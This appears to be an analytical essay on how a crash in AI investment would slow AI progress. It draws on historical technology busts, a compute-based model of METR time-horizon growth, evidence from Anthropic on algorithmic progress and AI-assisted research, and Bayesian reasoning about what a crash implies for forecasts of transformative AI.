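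*Between the Booms*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to its lowest point around 1999 and recovered only in the early 2010s. Yet the technology improved greatly in those years. In 1984 IBM had a speech recogniser that could recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe computer had to run overnight to transcribe one sentence. By 1997 Dragon Systems was selling a program that recognised 23,000 words on a home computer. Banks were using neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, to read cheques.

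These successes came from methods that had been unfashionable during the boom. Haigh argues that losing faith in the old approaches gave researchers more room for new ideas. More money in 1990 might have produced neural networks sooner, or it might have paid for more expert systems. It could not easily have bought the cheap computing power that neural networks needed. When a neural network won a major image recognition contest in 2012, it ran on graphics chips whose development video gamers had helped to pay for.

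### Railways that investors regretted

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s was far larger relative to the economy than any AI boom before the present one. Promoters told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile, but they usually cost 50% to 100% more. The East Anglian line cost more than twice its estimate. In 1855, after several years of service, it took in only £687 a mile before paying for coal and staff.

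Railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction spending kept rising until 1847 because investors had paid only a small deposit on their shares, and companies still demanded the remaining instalments after the crash. By the early 1850s spending had fallen by about three-quarters, and companies never built roughly a third of the mileage Parliament had approved.

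Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied Britain's railway mania in detail, calls it an investment disaster that left the country with a very useful national network. Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway in 1850 and about 9,000 in 1860. According to Property Chronicle, many small companies built new lines during the mania, but after 1850 only large ones such as the Great Western did.

By 1860 the economy was growing and towns were again competing for new railways, but investors still distrusted the companies, and hardly anyone would buy their ordinary shares. The companies found enough money for construction in other ways to start another boom. In a few years of the 1860s they built about half of all the track that Britain added between 1860 and 1914.

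### Telecoms and the dot-com crash

Telecoms companies of the late 1990s believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about twelvefold a year. Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the rate the companies believed, but only eightfold at the true rate. Companies laid so much fibre-optic cable that, by one estimate from 2002, only about 3% of it was in use.

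American telecom carriers cut their capital spending from about $118 billion in 2000 to about $57 billion in 2003. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12 billion. An investor from Singapore later bought about 60% of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Of the three largest long-distance carriers of 2000, AT&T and the former WorldCom had new owners by early 2006, and only Sprint had stayed independent.

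The carriers' networks kept running throughout the bust, and by Odlyzko's estimates US internet traffic roughly quadrupled in the two years after 2000. The cheap capacity helped later services such as YouTube, which started in 2005. Carriers spent less in 2020 than in 2000, but customers had much better connections. Carriers could install new lasers at the ends of an old fibre and send many times more data through it.

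Companies that developed network equipment suffered more. Nortel, one of the largest, cut its research spending by about half between 2000 and 2003 and went bankrupt in 2009. Its rival Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion in loans to buy its equipment, much as Nvidia now finances some of its customers. When those customers failed, Lucent lost both their business and the money it had lent them. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006.

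Internet start-ups lost their funding even faster. American venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to $20 billion in 2003 and did not pass its 2000 peak until 2018. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value. It had borrowed about $670 million from European investors in February 2000, a month before the market peaked, and without that money it might have failed even though its customers were still buying books. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 will have been similarly well timed if a long crash follows.

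### Memory chips and the last three makers

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of nearly every computer. One company's chips are much like another's, and a new factory takes years to build. Makers therefore tend to expand together when prices are high, then all lose money when the new factories open.

Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, left the business in 1985 after Japanese competitors drove prices down. About 20 companies still made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but by 2013 three of them, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, had more than 90% of the market. Each bust was short. After the financial crisis, for example, the chip industry as a whole cut capital spending by about 40% in 2009 and then roughly doubled it in 2010.

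The firms that dropped out show how differently a failure can end:

- Qimonda, a German maker, went bankrupt in January 2009 after a government rescue fell through, and it closed its factories. A decade later the Chinese company CXMT said it had built its technology partly on Qimonda's technical documents.
- Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, received government-backed support in 2009 but went bankrupt in February 2012 with debts of about $5.5 billion. Micron bought it the next year and kept its main factory running.
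- Hynix, a South Korean maker, nearly went bankrupt in 2001. Its banks exchanged debt for shares, and the conglomerate SK took control in 2012. As SK Hynix, it now makes much of the fast memory inside Nvidia's AI chips.

Memory chips kept improving through these downturns, partly because Samsung invested during them while weaker rivals could not. The price of a given amount of memory has fallen more slowly since the early 2010s. Having only three big makers may have contributed, but engineers were also finding it harder to shrink the capacitors that store the data. Having fewer competitors does not necessarily slow progress, but it makes progress depend more on a few managers' decisions.

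### Who cuts research when money is short

In theory, a recession is a good time for research. Existing products are selling badly, so firms can more easily spare staff from making them to develop new ones. Philippe Aghion and four other economists tested this using data on about 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. They used records of missed payments to suppliers to identify firms that were short of credit.

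Firms with good credit put a larger share of their investment into research when business was bad. Firms short of credit cut that share in bad times and raised it by less in good times. If AI companies behave the same way, a crash would shift research from independent labs to companies such as Google, and a lab that lost its funding for two years might not catch up in the two years after.

Evidence from American technology companies suggests the same. James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen found in 2009 that young companies' research depended heavily on their cash flow and on selling shares, while mature companies' research did not. They calculated that changes in the supply of this money could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s.

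Savings can protect research for a while. In a later study, Brown and Petersen estimated that young companies used their cash reserves to smooth out about three-quarters of the swing in research spending that the boom and bust of 1998 to 2002 would otherwise have caused. Firms have good reason to do this because a research team is hard to rebuild once its members leave. Anthropic has such a reserve, and OpenAI has a much smaller one relative to its losses.

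Innovation across an economy can hold up even when many firms are in trouble. Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas studied American companies in the Great Depression and found that those in counties with failing banks produced fewer and less important patents. The national damage was limited because many research-intensive firms were in places with healthier banks or needed less capital. Frontier AI has less of this protection, because it needs a great deal of capital and about a dozen companies do most of the work.

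These studies also cover firms that spent most of their research money on salaries. A frontier lab spends more on compute than on salaries, and could in principle cut compute without losing its staff. But researchers cannot do much without compute, and may leave for a company that has it.

### How far the old cases fit AI

Surplus AI chips will lose their value faster than fibre or railway track did. Track laid in 1847 and fibre laid in 2000 were still useful when demand caught up years later, but a chip bought in 2026 would be badly outdated by 2031. Leftovers from an AI bust would therefore be most useful in the first two or three years. They could help with a quick recovery, but after a slump as long as the railways', little except the sites would still be useful.

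Strong demand for AI is a better reason for optimism. The entire Lisp machine market in 1986 was worth about $600 million a year in today's money. Anthropic now earns that much in a little over three days. Symbolics ran out of customers, while AI companies in 2026 still don't have enough compute to serve theirs.

Strong demand protects a technology better than it protects the companies that sell it. WorldCom collapsed while internet traffic was doubling every year, and railway shareholders lost their money while passengers filled the trains. In both cases, companies had spent too much for the revenue they could expect, which is also the main danger for OpenAI.

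Governments paid for most AI research in the 1970s and much of it in the 1980s, so officials could cut the field's funding even when customer demand hadn't changed. Most of the money now comes from companies and private investors. Another winter like Britain's is therefore unlikely, but private funding can fall faster. A university grant usually runs for several years, whereas investors can refuse a lab's next funding round within weeks. Compute commitments slow the decline somewhat, as the railway instalments did.

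During AI's last winter, buyers of personal computers and video games were paying for better chips, so the computing power available to AI researchers kept growing regardless of confidence in AI. AI companies are now the most important customers for the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers might develop new generations more slowly, and researchers could not count on the same growth in computing power.

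The telecoms crash most closely matches the labs' finances, because it also involved real demand, heavy debts and suppliers that lent to their own customers. Memory chip busts are the best guide to which companies would survive, since rich firms kept investing while weaker ones failed. The AI winter of the late 1980s would become the better comparison if current methods stopped improving, but there is little sign of that in late 2026.

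### Technologies that did not come back

Looking only at famous busts makes recovery seem more certain than it is. People still discuss the railway mania and the dot-com crash because railways and the internet went on to change the world. Few people write about busts in technologies that never became important.

The sample also leaves out booms that ended well, and heavy speculation on a new technology does not prove that a crash will follow. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s, that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. Relative to the economy, it was as large as an investment of about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010.

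Expert systems never recovered as a route to general AI. Programmers kept the idea and sold it as "business rules" software, but researchers stopped expecting that enough hand-written rules would make a machine intelligent. AI as a field recovered because it had other methods. Machine translation had a similar history. The US government withdrew its funding after a critical report in 1966, and IBM made the next major advance only in the late 1980s, with statistical methods.

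Nuclear power in the United States is a more worrying example, because the technology worked. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, then cancelled every order they placed after 1974. After 1978 they ordered no more for about three decades. Operators improved their existing plants, raising output from less than 60% of capacity in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. But the country largely lost its ability to build new ones cheaply. When construction resumed in Georgia, the two new reactors cost more than twice the original estimate.

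France and South Korea kept building reactors, so the American bust did not end progress everywhere. American orders had dried up before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which often gets the blame for the bust. Electricity use was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates had risen, and reactors were costing far more than planned.

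## How far AI progress slows when spending slows

When spending on AI falls, compute grows more slowly, but the effect is smaller than the cut because companies keep the chips they already have. The resulting slowdown in AI progress is harder to estimate because it depends on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without a growing supply of compute.

### Last year's chips still work

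Suppose the world has 100 units of installed compute and the total doubles every year. Buyers added 50 units last year and plan to add 100 this year. If they buy only half of what they planned, and no old chips wear out, installed compute still grows by 50%, to 150 units.

Those 50 units are as many as buyers added the year before. In an industry that doubles every year, halving planned purchases only returns them to last year's level, which is too mild to count as a collapse.

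Research compute can change by a different amount than total compute. If labs used half of the 100 units for research before the crash and a third of the 150 afterwards, they would have 50 units for research in both years. A lab short of money has a reason to shift compute from research to serving customers, because customers pay for the compute that serves them. Mergers could have the opposite effect, since two equal labs that combined could give one project twice as much compute as either had before.

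### A model of compute and progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI. It measures progress by the 50% time horizon. METR, the nonprofit where Becker works, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate over roughly those years.

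The argument is easiest to follow if "growth" means the number of doublings per year, so that something that quadruples every year grows twice as fast as something that doubles. It has three steps:

1. The time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of a lab's methods, A. In symbols, Y = F(A × C). Doubling the efficiency of the methods is worth as much as doubling the compute.
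2. Methods improve through experiments, which use compute E. The growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed it up, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If A grew any faster than that, the bottom of the fraction would outgrow the top and slow it down again.
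3. Each doubling of A × C multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The growth of Y is therefore a constant times the sum of the growth of C and the growth of A. If labs divide their compute between training and experiments in stable proportions, C, E and A all speed up or slow down together.

The growth of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

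By the paper's estimates, doubling training compute without changing the methods multiplies the time horizon by about 1.37. If experimental compute doubles too, methods eventually become about 1.9 times as efficient, and the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.85 in total. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, where compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, because it leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which progress depends on staff as well as compute, with staff growing 60% a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This assumes that hiring continues as before, which is unlikely in a crash.

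The historical data alone cannot show that compute caused the progress, because staff numbers, training data and revenue grew over the same years, and each would also correlate with a steadily rising time horizon.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the third step directly. It implies that, among models built with the same methods, multiplying compute by a given factor should always multiply the time horizon by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. They used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but were built with nearly the same methods. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other time horizons from benchmark scores.

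The results covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope for all 30 data points gave a fit of 0.906, where 1 would be perfect. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest one to make full use of its compute. Adjusting for this improved the fit to 0.949.

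This is good evidence that larger training runs give predictable gains when methods stay the same. It does not show that methods improve in proportion to experimental compute, the assumption that matters more in a crash. The paper does not present the test as decisive, since it covers only two families and the gains may still shrink at the largest sizes.

### Long delays from a permanent slowdown

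Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth would continue at the slower rate after 2030.

On this path, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because a model's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% time horizon, so more doublings remain when the slowdown begins, and each takes longer than before.

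Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months before the slowdown and every 14 months after it. A milestone two doublings away then takes 28 months instead of 14, a delay of 14 months. For a milestone five doublings away, the delay is 35 months.

The delays would be longer still if each increase in compute brought a smaller gain than the last, a possibility raised by the weaker results for the largest models. Under this assumption, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

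OpenAI made its projections when it expected to keep growing, so these figures do not forecast a crash. The company has since raised its planned spending. The delays are long because compute growth never recovers in this scenario, but after a crash the industry might return to its old growth rate within a few years.

### What METR has measured since

AI has progressed faster than either path suggested. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure, according to an Anthropic article reposted by 53AI. A one-month task takes a person about 170 working hours, which is 3.4 doublings more. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, models would reach one month in spring 2028. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives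 a faster rate of one doubling every four months. Models would then reach one month in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's old projections was due to begin.

Compute growth does not explain the time horizon doubling every four months, which is an eightfold increase per year. Compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You). If each dollar also buys 40% more compute every year, the two labs' compute has grown about 5.6-fold and 4.2-fold a year. If the time horizon still grew only as fast as compute, as it did at OpenAI up to 2025, it would be rising more slowly.

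Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when progress on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks became 90% faster. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

The recent speedup may have been a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning took up only 1% of a lab's training compute, the lab could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Once it takes up half, the lab can increase it tenfold only by buying far more compute. If labs have reached that point, a crash would hurt progress more than it would have in 2024.

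Some of the speed-up may also come from how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easy stretch as progress seemed to accelerate. But they have since gone from 30 minutes to 16 hours, so the easy stretch cannot fully explain the speed-up.

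METR's time horizons are uncertain, but their doubling time is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people need for the tasks. If the estimates of how long people need were off by as much as people usually differ from each other, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If time horizons double every four months, that error would move the date of a milestone by about five months.

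Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. For its November 2026 update, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. If research depends on the kind of judgment needed to design useful tests, the time horizon makes AI look closer to doing research than it is.

### The delay from a temporary slump

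The model also gives a rule for a temporary slump. If growth runs at a fraction s of its normal rate for T years, AI makes s × T years' worth of normal progress in that time. This puts it T × (1 − s) years behind schedule, and it stays that far behind after growth returns to normal. For example, three years at half speed cause a delay of 18 months.

Applying the rule to chip purchases requires converting growth into doublings. In the example of 100 units, halving planned purchases reduced the year's growth from 100% to 50%. A 50% increase is more than half of a doubling, because two in a row multiply the total by 2.25. Each is worth about 0.58 of a doubling, so the delay is 0.42 of a year, or five months.

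| Purchases in the crash year | Installed compute at the end | Share of normal growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, as planned | 200 | 100% | none |
| 50 units, the same as last year | 150 | 58% | 5 months |
| 25 units, half of last year's | 125 | 32% | 8 months |
| None | 100 | 0% | 12 months |

The delay is somewhat longer if compute normally grows faster. When the world's AI compute triples every year, as it did in 2025, a year without growth in purchases causes a delay of about six and a half months.

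All these figures assume that growth returns to normal immediately after the crash, which would take a very strong recovery. If the crash year ends with 150 units, compute can double the next year only if buyers add 150, three times as many as in the crash year. If purchases instead start doubling again from their lower level, buyers add 100 units, then 200, then 400. Purchases then stay one year behind the old plan, and the delay in compute gradually rises from five months to almost 12.

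A crash might also take time to affect the models customers can use, because the labs have better models they have not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 179.4. The company's best internal model in November scored 186.3, and its gain over Fable 5.2 was nearly three-quarters as large as Fable 5.2's gain over Fable 5. Anthropic could therefore release a noticeably better model even if research stopped completely.

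### When compute shrinks

The rule breaks down if research compute falls, because it then implies that AI gets worse. If compute halves in a year when it would normally double, s is −1 and the rule gives a delay of two years, which puts the time horizon back at its level of a year earlier. But labs would still have their best models, and researchers would still know the methods they had already found.

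The mistake comes from the model's second step, which describes the long run, when methods improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods get most of the way to that rate within months while compute is growing very fast, but the adjustment takes longer when growth is slow. If compute is shrinking, the long-run formula implies that methods get worse, which makes no sense. In the original equation, methods improve as long as labs run any experiments.

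Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods become about 3.5 times as efficient every year, although the figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 37. As a rough calculation, suppose a lab loses half its compute and its methods then double in efficiency half as often, so they become about 1.9 times as efficient each year. After a year, the remaining compute with the better methods would be equivalent to about 94% of what the lab had before, and the lab would pass its old position after about 13 months. If ideas also get harder to find, as in the model, this would take closer to 19 months, assuming that halving experiments halves the initial rate of improvement.

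Progress at the frontier would therefore stop for a year or more and then resume slowly, though this may be too pessimistic about the first year. OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so a lab could keep its largest run at full size for a while by making deeper cuts to its experiments. This would slow its progress later, because it would have fewer new methods to use.

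### Whether methods matter more than money

The strongest recent evidence that progress can outlast a spending slump comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures on the company's models since 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run.

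A lab much poorer than Anthropic could still afford to train on this scale. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, this costs about $190 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter.

The statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest ones may have used more. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov suggests that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the best models still need larger runs. backslashN notes that Anthropic has confirmed its figure includes reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't omit a large part of the training.

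Kaplan's figures also show large gains without better pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, about 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

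These comparisons show how much a new training method can add. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, and working out how to do it well took many experiments. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cheap final run may depend on expensive earlier research, so its cost is a poor guide to how little money a lab could operate on.

The effect of a crash therefore depends less on how much progress comes from methods than on whether new methods need more compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, methods supply nearly half of the growth in A × C, but their progress slows when compute growth slows. If methods instead supplied three-quarters of all progress and needed no extra compute, halving the growth of compute would slow progress by only an eighth. A three-year slump would then delay progress by 4.5 months instead of 18.

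### AI that does AI research

If AI takes over more of the research, methods might improve quickly even with little new money. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that this may speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

There are signs that this has begun. METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the company's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but found no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,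 to keep it from helping competitors.

In the extreme case, AI would improve its own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers call this a software-only singularity or a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in their main model by assuming that only experimental compute limits new methods. If it happened, the delays they estimate would be far too long, and a crash that came after it started might barely slow progress.

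Current models do not seem to have reached that point. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The model did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but choosing a research direction has no checkable answer.

### Experiments need chips

Even very productive researchers need compute to test their ideas. An anonymous post used this point to dispute METR's assessment that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary. The post argued that a sensible lab gives researchers more compute when AI makes them more productive, and that METR had credited AI with the effects of both the higher productivity and the extra compute.

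The post's estimate used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that estimate, AI accounted for 44% of the acceleration and extra compute for 36%, with the remaining 20% unexplained. One Anthropic researcher had said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on writing code.

The same formula can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a crash. If AI doubled researchers' productivity while compute stayed the same, progress would be 46% faster. If a crash also halved the lab's research compute, progress would be only about 7% faster than before, so AI's help would roughly make up for the lost compute.

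METR saw no serious shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic over the following 12 months because, according to its post, Anthropic can assign more compute to research. That would be much harder in a crash. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a lab with fewer chips could run fewer of them.

The post's own estimate assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last, a weakness its author acknowledges. In practice, a lab may have to outbid other buyers for chips or divert them from paying customers. If the cost of extra compute rose steeply, Anthropic would have added less of it, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

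Some methods also improve efficiency much more in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, the gains from such methods would stop growing too. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow very much in that time. He calls on companies to publish the data that would settle the matter.

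The rule of T × (1 − s) probably overstates the delay from a short slump in which compute keeps growing. Labs would keep improving their methods for a while with the compute they already had, and AI could do more of the research. The case for a small delay is weaker if research compute falls, because nobody has shown that AI can improve quickly with fewer experiments.

### Why Anthropic's training delay costs so little

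On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

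Under the rule above, six weeks with no progress at all would cause a six-week delay. The delay here is only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of that, because Anthropic is postponing one stage of one model while its researchers keep working. They can continue to run experiments and use what they learn once pretraining starts.

Lifland expects larger effects from limits on using new models for research. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop better AI. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of very fast progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These limits have a larger effect in his model because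 they slow the research itself and apply again each time a lab builds a better model.

A funding crash would also affect research directly, because labs would have less compute for experiments and might lose staff. They could not count on a return to normal after six weeks. If only Anthropic ran into trouble, OpenAI and Google could keep advancing the frontier and might hire some of its researchers. But no lab could make up for the others if all of them had to cut back at once.

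## How a downturn should change forecasts of transformative AI

A crash would give forecasters two possible reasons to expect transformative AI later. It would slow the work by reducing money and compute. It might also show that the models were less capable or less useful than investors had believed, if that was why they left.

In October 2025, a person who opened a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum thought AI was in a bubble, because investors were counting on productivity gains that had not appeared. They asked whether a crash would change anyone's mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. One participant replied that money is an input to AGI, so a lab that lost its funding would get there later even if it had been close. The participant gave a crash much less weight as a sign of whether AGI was near, because shares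 might fall after export controls on rare earths, trouble in Taiwan, slightly disappointing sales or one struggling company's decision to give up on language models.

### Armstrong's argument

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks a bubble would reveal far more. In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, written around the end of 2025, he argues that there would certainly be no bubble if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, were a quick path to AGI. By his argument, a bubble would mean that LLMs are not a quick path and that the world has more time to prepare.

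Armstrong uses "bubble" to mean that AI companies cannot earn enough to justify the investment in them. His evidence included poor returns for businesses that had adopted AI, models that still made things up, and the absence of mass unemployment or a surge of new products.

The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but Armstrong himself gives a reason to doubt the premise. Free models were a few months to a year behind the best ones, so anyone with some chips could offer a similar service cheaply, which limited what the leaders could charge. He therefore accepts that AI might transform the economy while its developers fail to make money from it. The first company to build AGI might likewise never recover its costs if competitors could copy it within a year. Armstrong could answer that even one year as the only company with AGI would be worth a fortune, but a lab might still run out of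 money before building it.

One commenter raised the same timing objection to his evidence. If AGI is three to five years away, AI will still be worse than people at most tasks for much of that time, so its economic effects should look modest until shortly before AGI arrives.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. Armstrong thought the best models were improving only slowly outside coding. Progress on broad benchmarks has since been fast, and Anthropic's revenue has grown to $17 billion a quarter. OpenAI's losses still fit his description of a bubble.

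### What moved prices in autumn 2026

AI shares can also fall when AI does well, which weakens Armstrong's argument. In early 2025, investors sold AI shares because DeepSeek's cheap model was so good.

Worries about debt drove the AI selloff of October 2026. In *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story*, the investor Peter Diamandis (2026) reports that CoreWeave and Nebius lost more than 30% of their value in a month and IREN lost 40%. Some CoreWeave bonds yielded 15% to 16%, which suggests that investors feared a default. CoreWeave owed more than $50 billion in loans and leases, and its only income came from renting out chips. Diamandis has reason to defend the technology, but the bond yields support his explanation. Lenders can worry about a company like this even if AI is improving quickly, because better models don't guarantee that it will earn enough to pay the interest on its loans.

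The November sell-off had a political trigger. Voters had just passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data centre construction, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). The day after the election, the electricity company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13%. Nvidia fell only 3%, and some of the biggest technology companies rose. This is roughly what one would expect if investors thought fewer new data centres would be built.

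The cause of the much larger fall on 5 November is harder to identify. Chipmakers lost the most, while consumer staples shares rose 1.5%. Investors might have sold chipmakers because of limits on building, high prices or doubts about AI's usefulness. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) links the fall to the Democratic victories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage had not established that the election was the only cause.

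Evidence about the technology itself pointed to faster progress. On 10 November, five days after the sell-off, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

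The main reason for the change was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

### How much a crash should count

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is stalling, and that a crash is 80% likely if progress is stalling and 30% likely if it isn't. In 100 such situations, progress is stalling in 20, and 16 of those have a crash. Progress continues in the other 80, and 24 of those have a crash. Progress is therefore stalling in 16 of the 40 situations with a crash, so a crash should raise the forecaster's estimate of a stall from 20% to 40%.

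The more a stall in AI progress raises the chance of a crash, the more a crash should raise the estimated probability of a stall. If an election causes the crash, and would have caused it whether or not AI was improving, the estimate should stay at 20%. In practice it might rise a little, because investors may overreact to an election when they already doubt the technology.

| Chance of a stall before the crash | Chance of this crash if progress is stalling | Chance of this crash if it is not | Chance of a stall after the crash |
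|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 12% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 80% | 30% | 12% |

The last row is probably closest to the situation in late 2026, when there was little sign of a stall. A forecaster who starts with a 5% probability of a stall should still think one unlikely after a crash.

The cause of a crash is often uncertain. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, would move to 40% if the crash reflected AI's abilities, and is 80% sure that it had nothing to do with them. The forecaster can take a weighted average, which gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

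A modest change in the chance of a stall can move a forecast by years. If a stall would delay transformative AI by ten years, raising its probability from 20% to 40% adds two years to the expected date, while three years of progress at half speed would add 18 months. So if a crash reveals a serious problem with the technology, that news could change the forecast more than the lost funding does.

Forecasters should not simply add the two delays. If current methods have stopped working, more compute would not have helped much, so losing it adds little delay. Lost funding causes the most delay when AI is still improving, which is also when a crash provides the least evidence about the technology.

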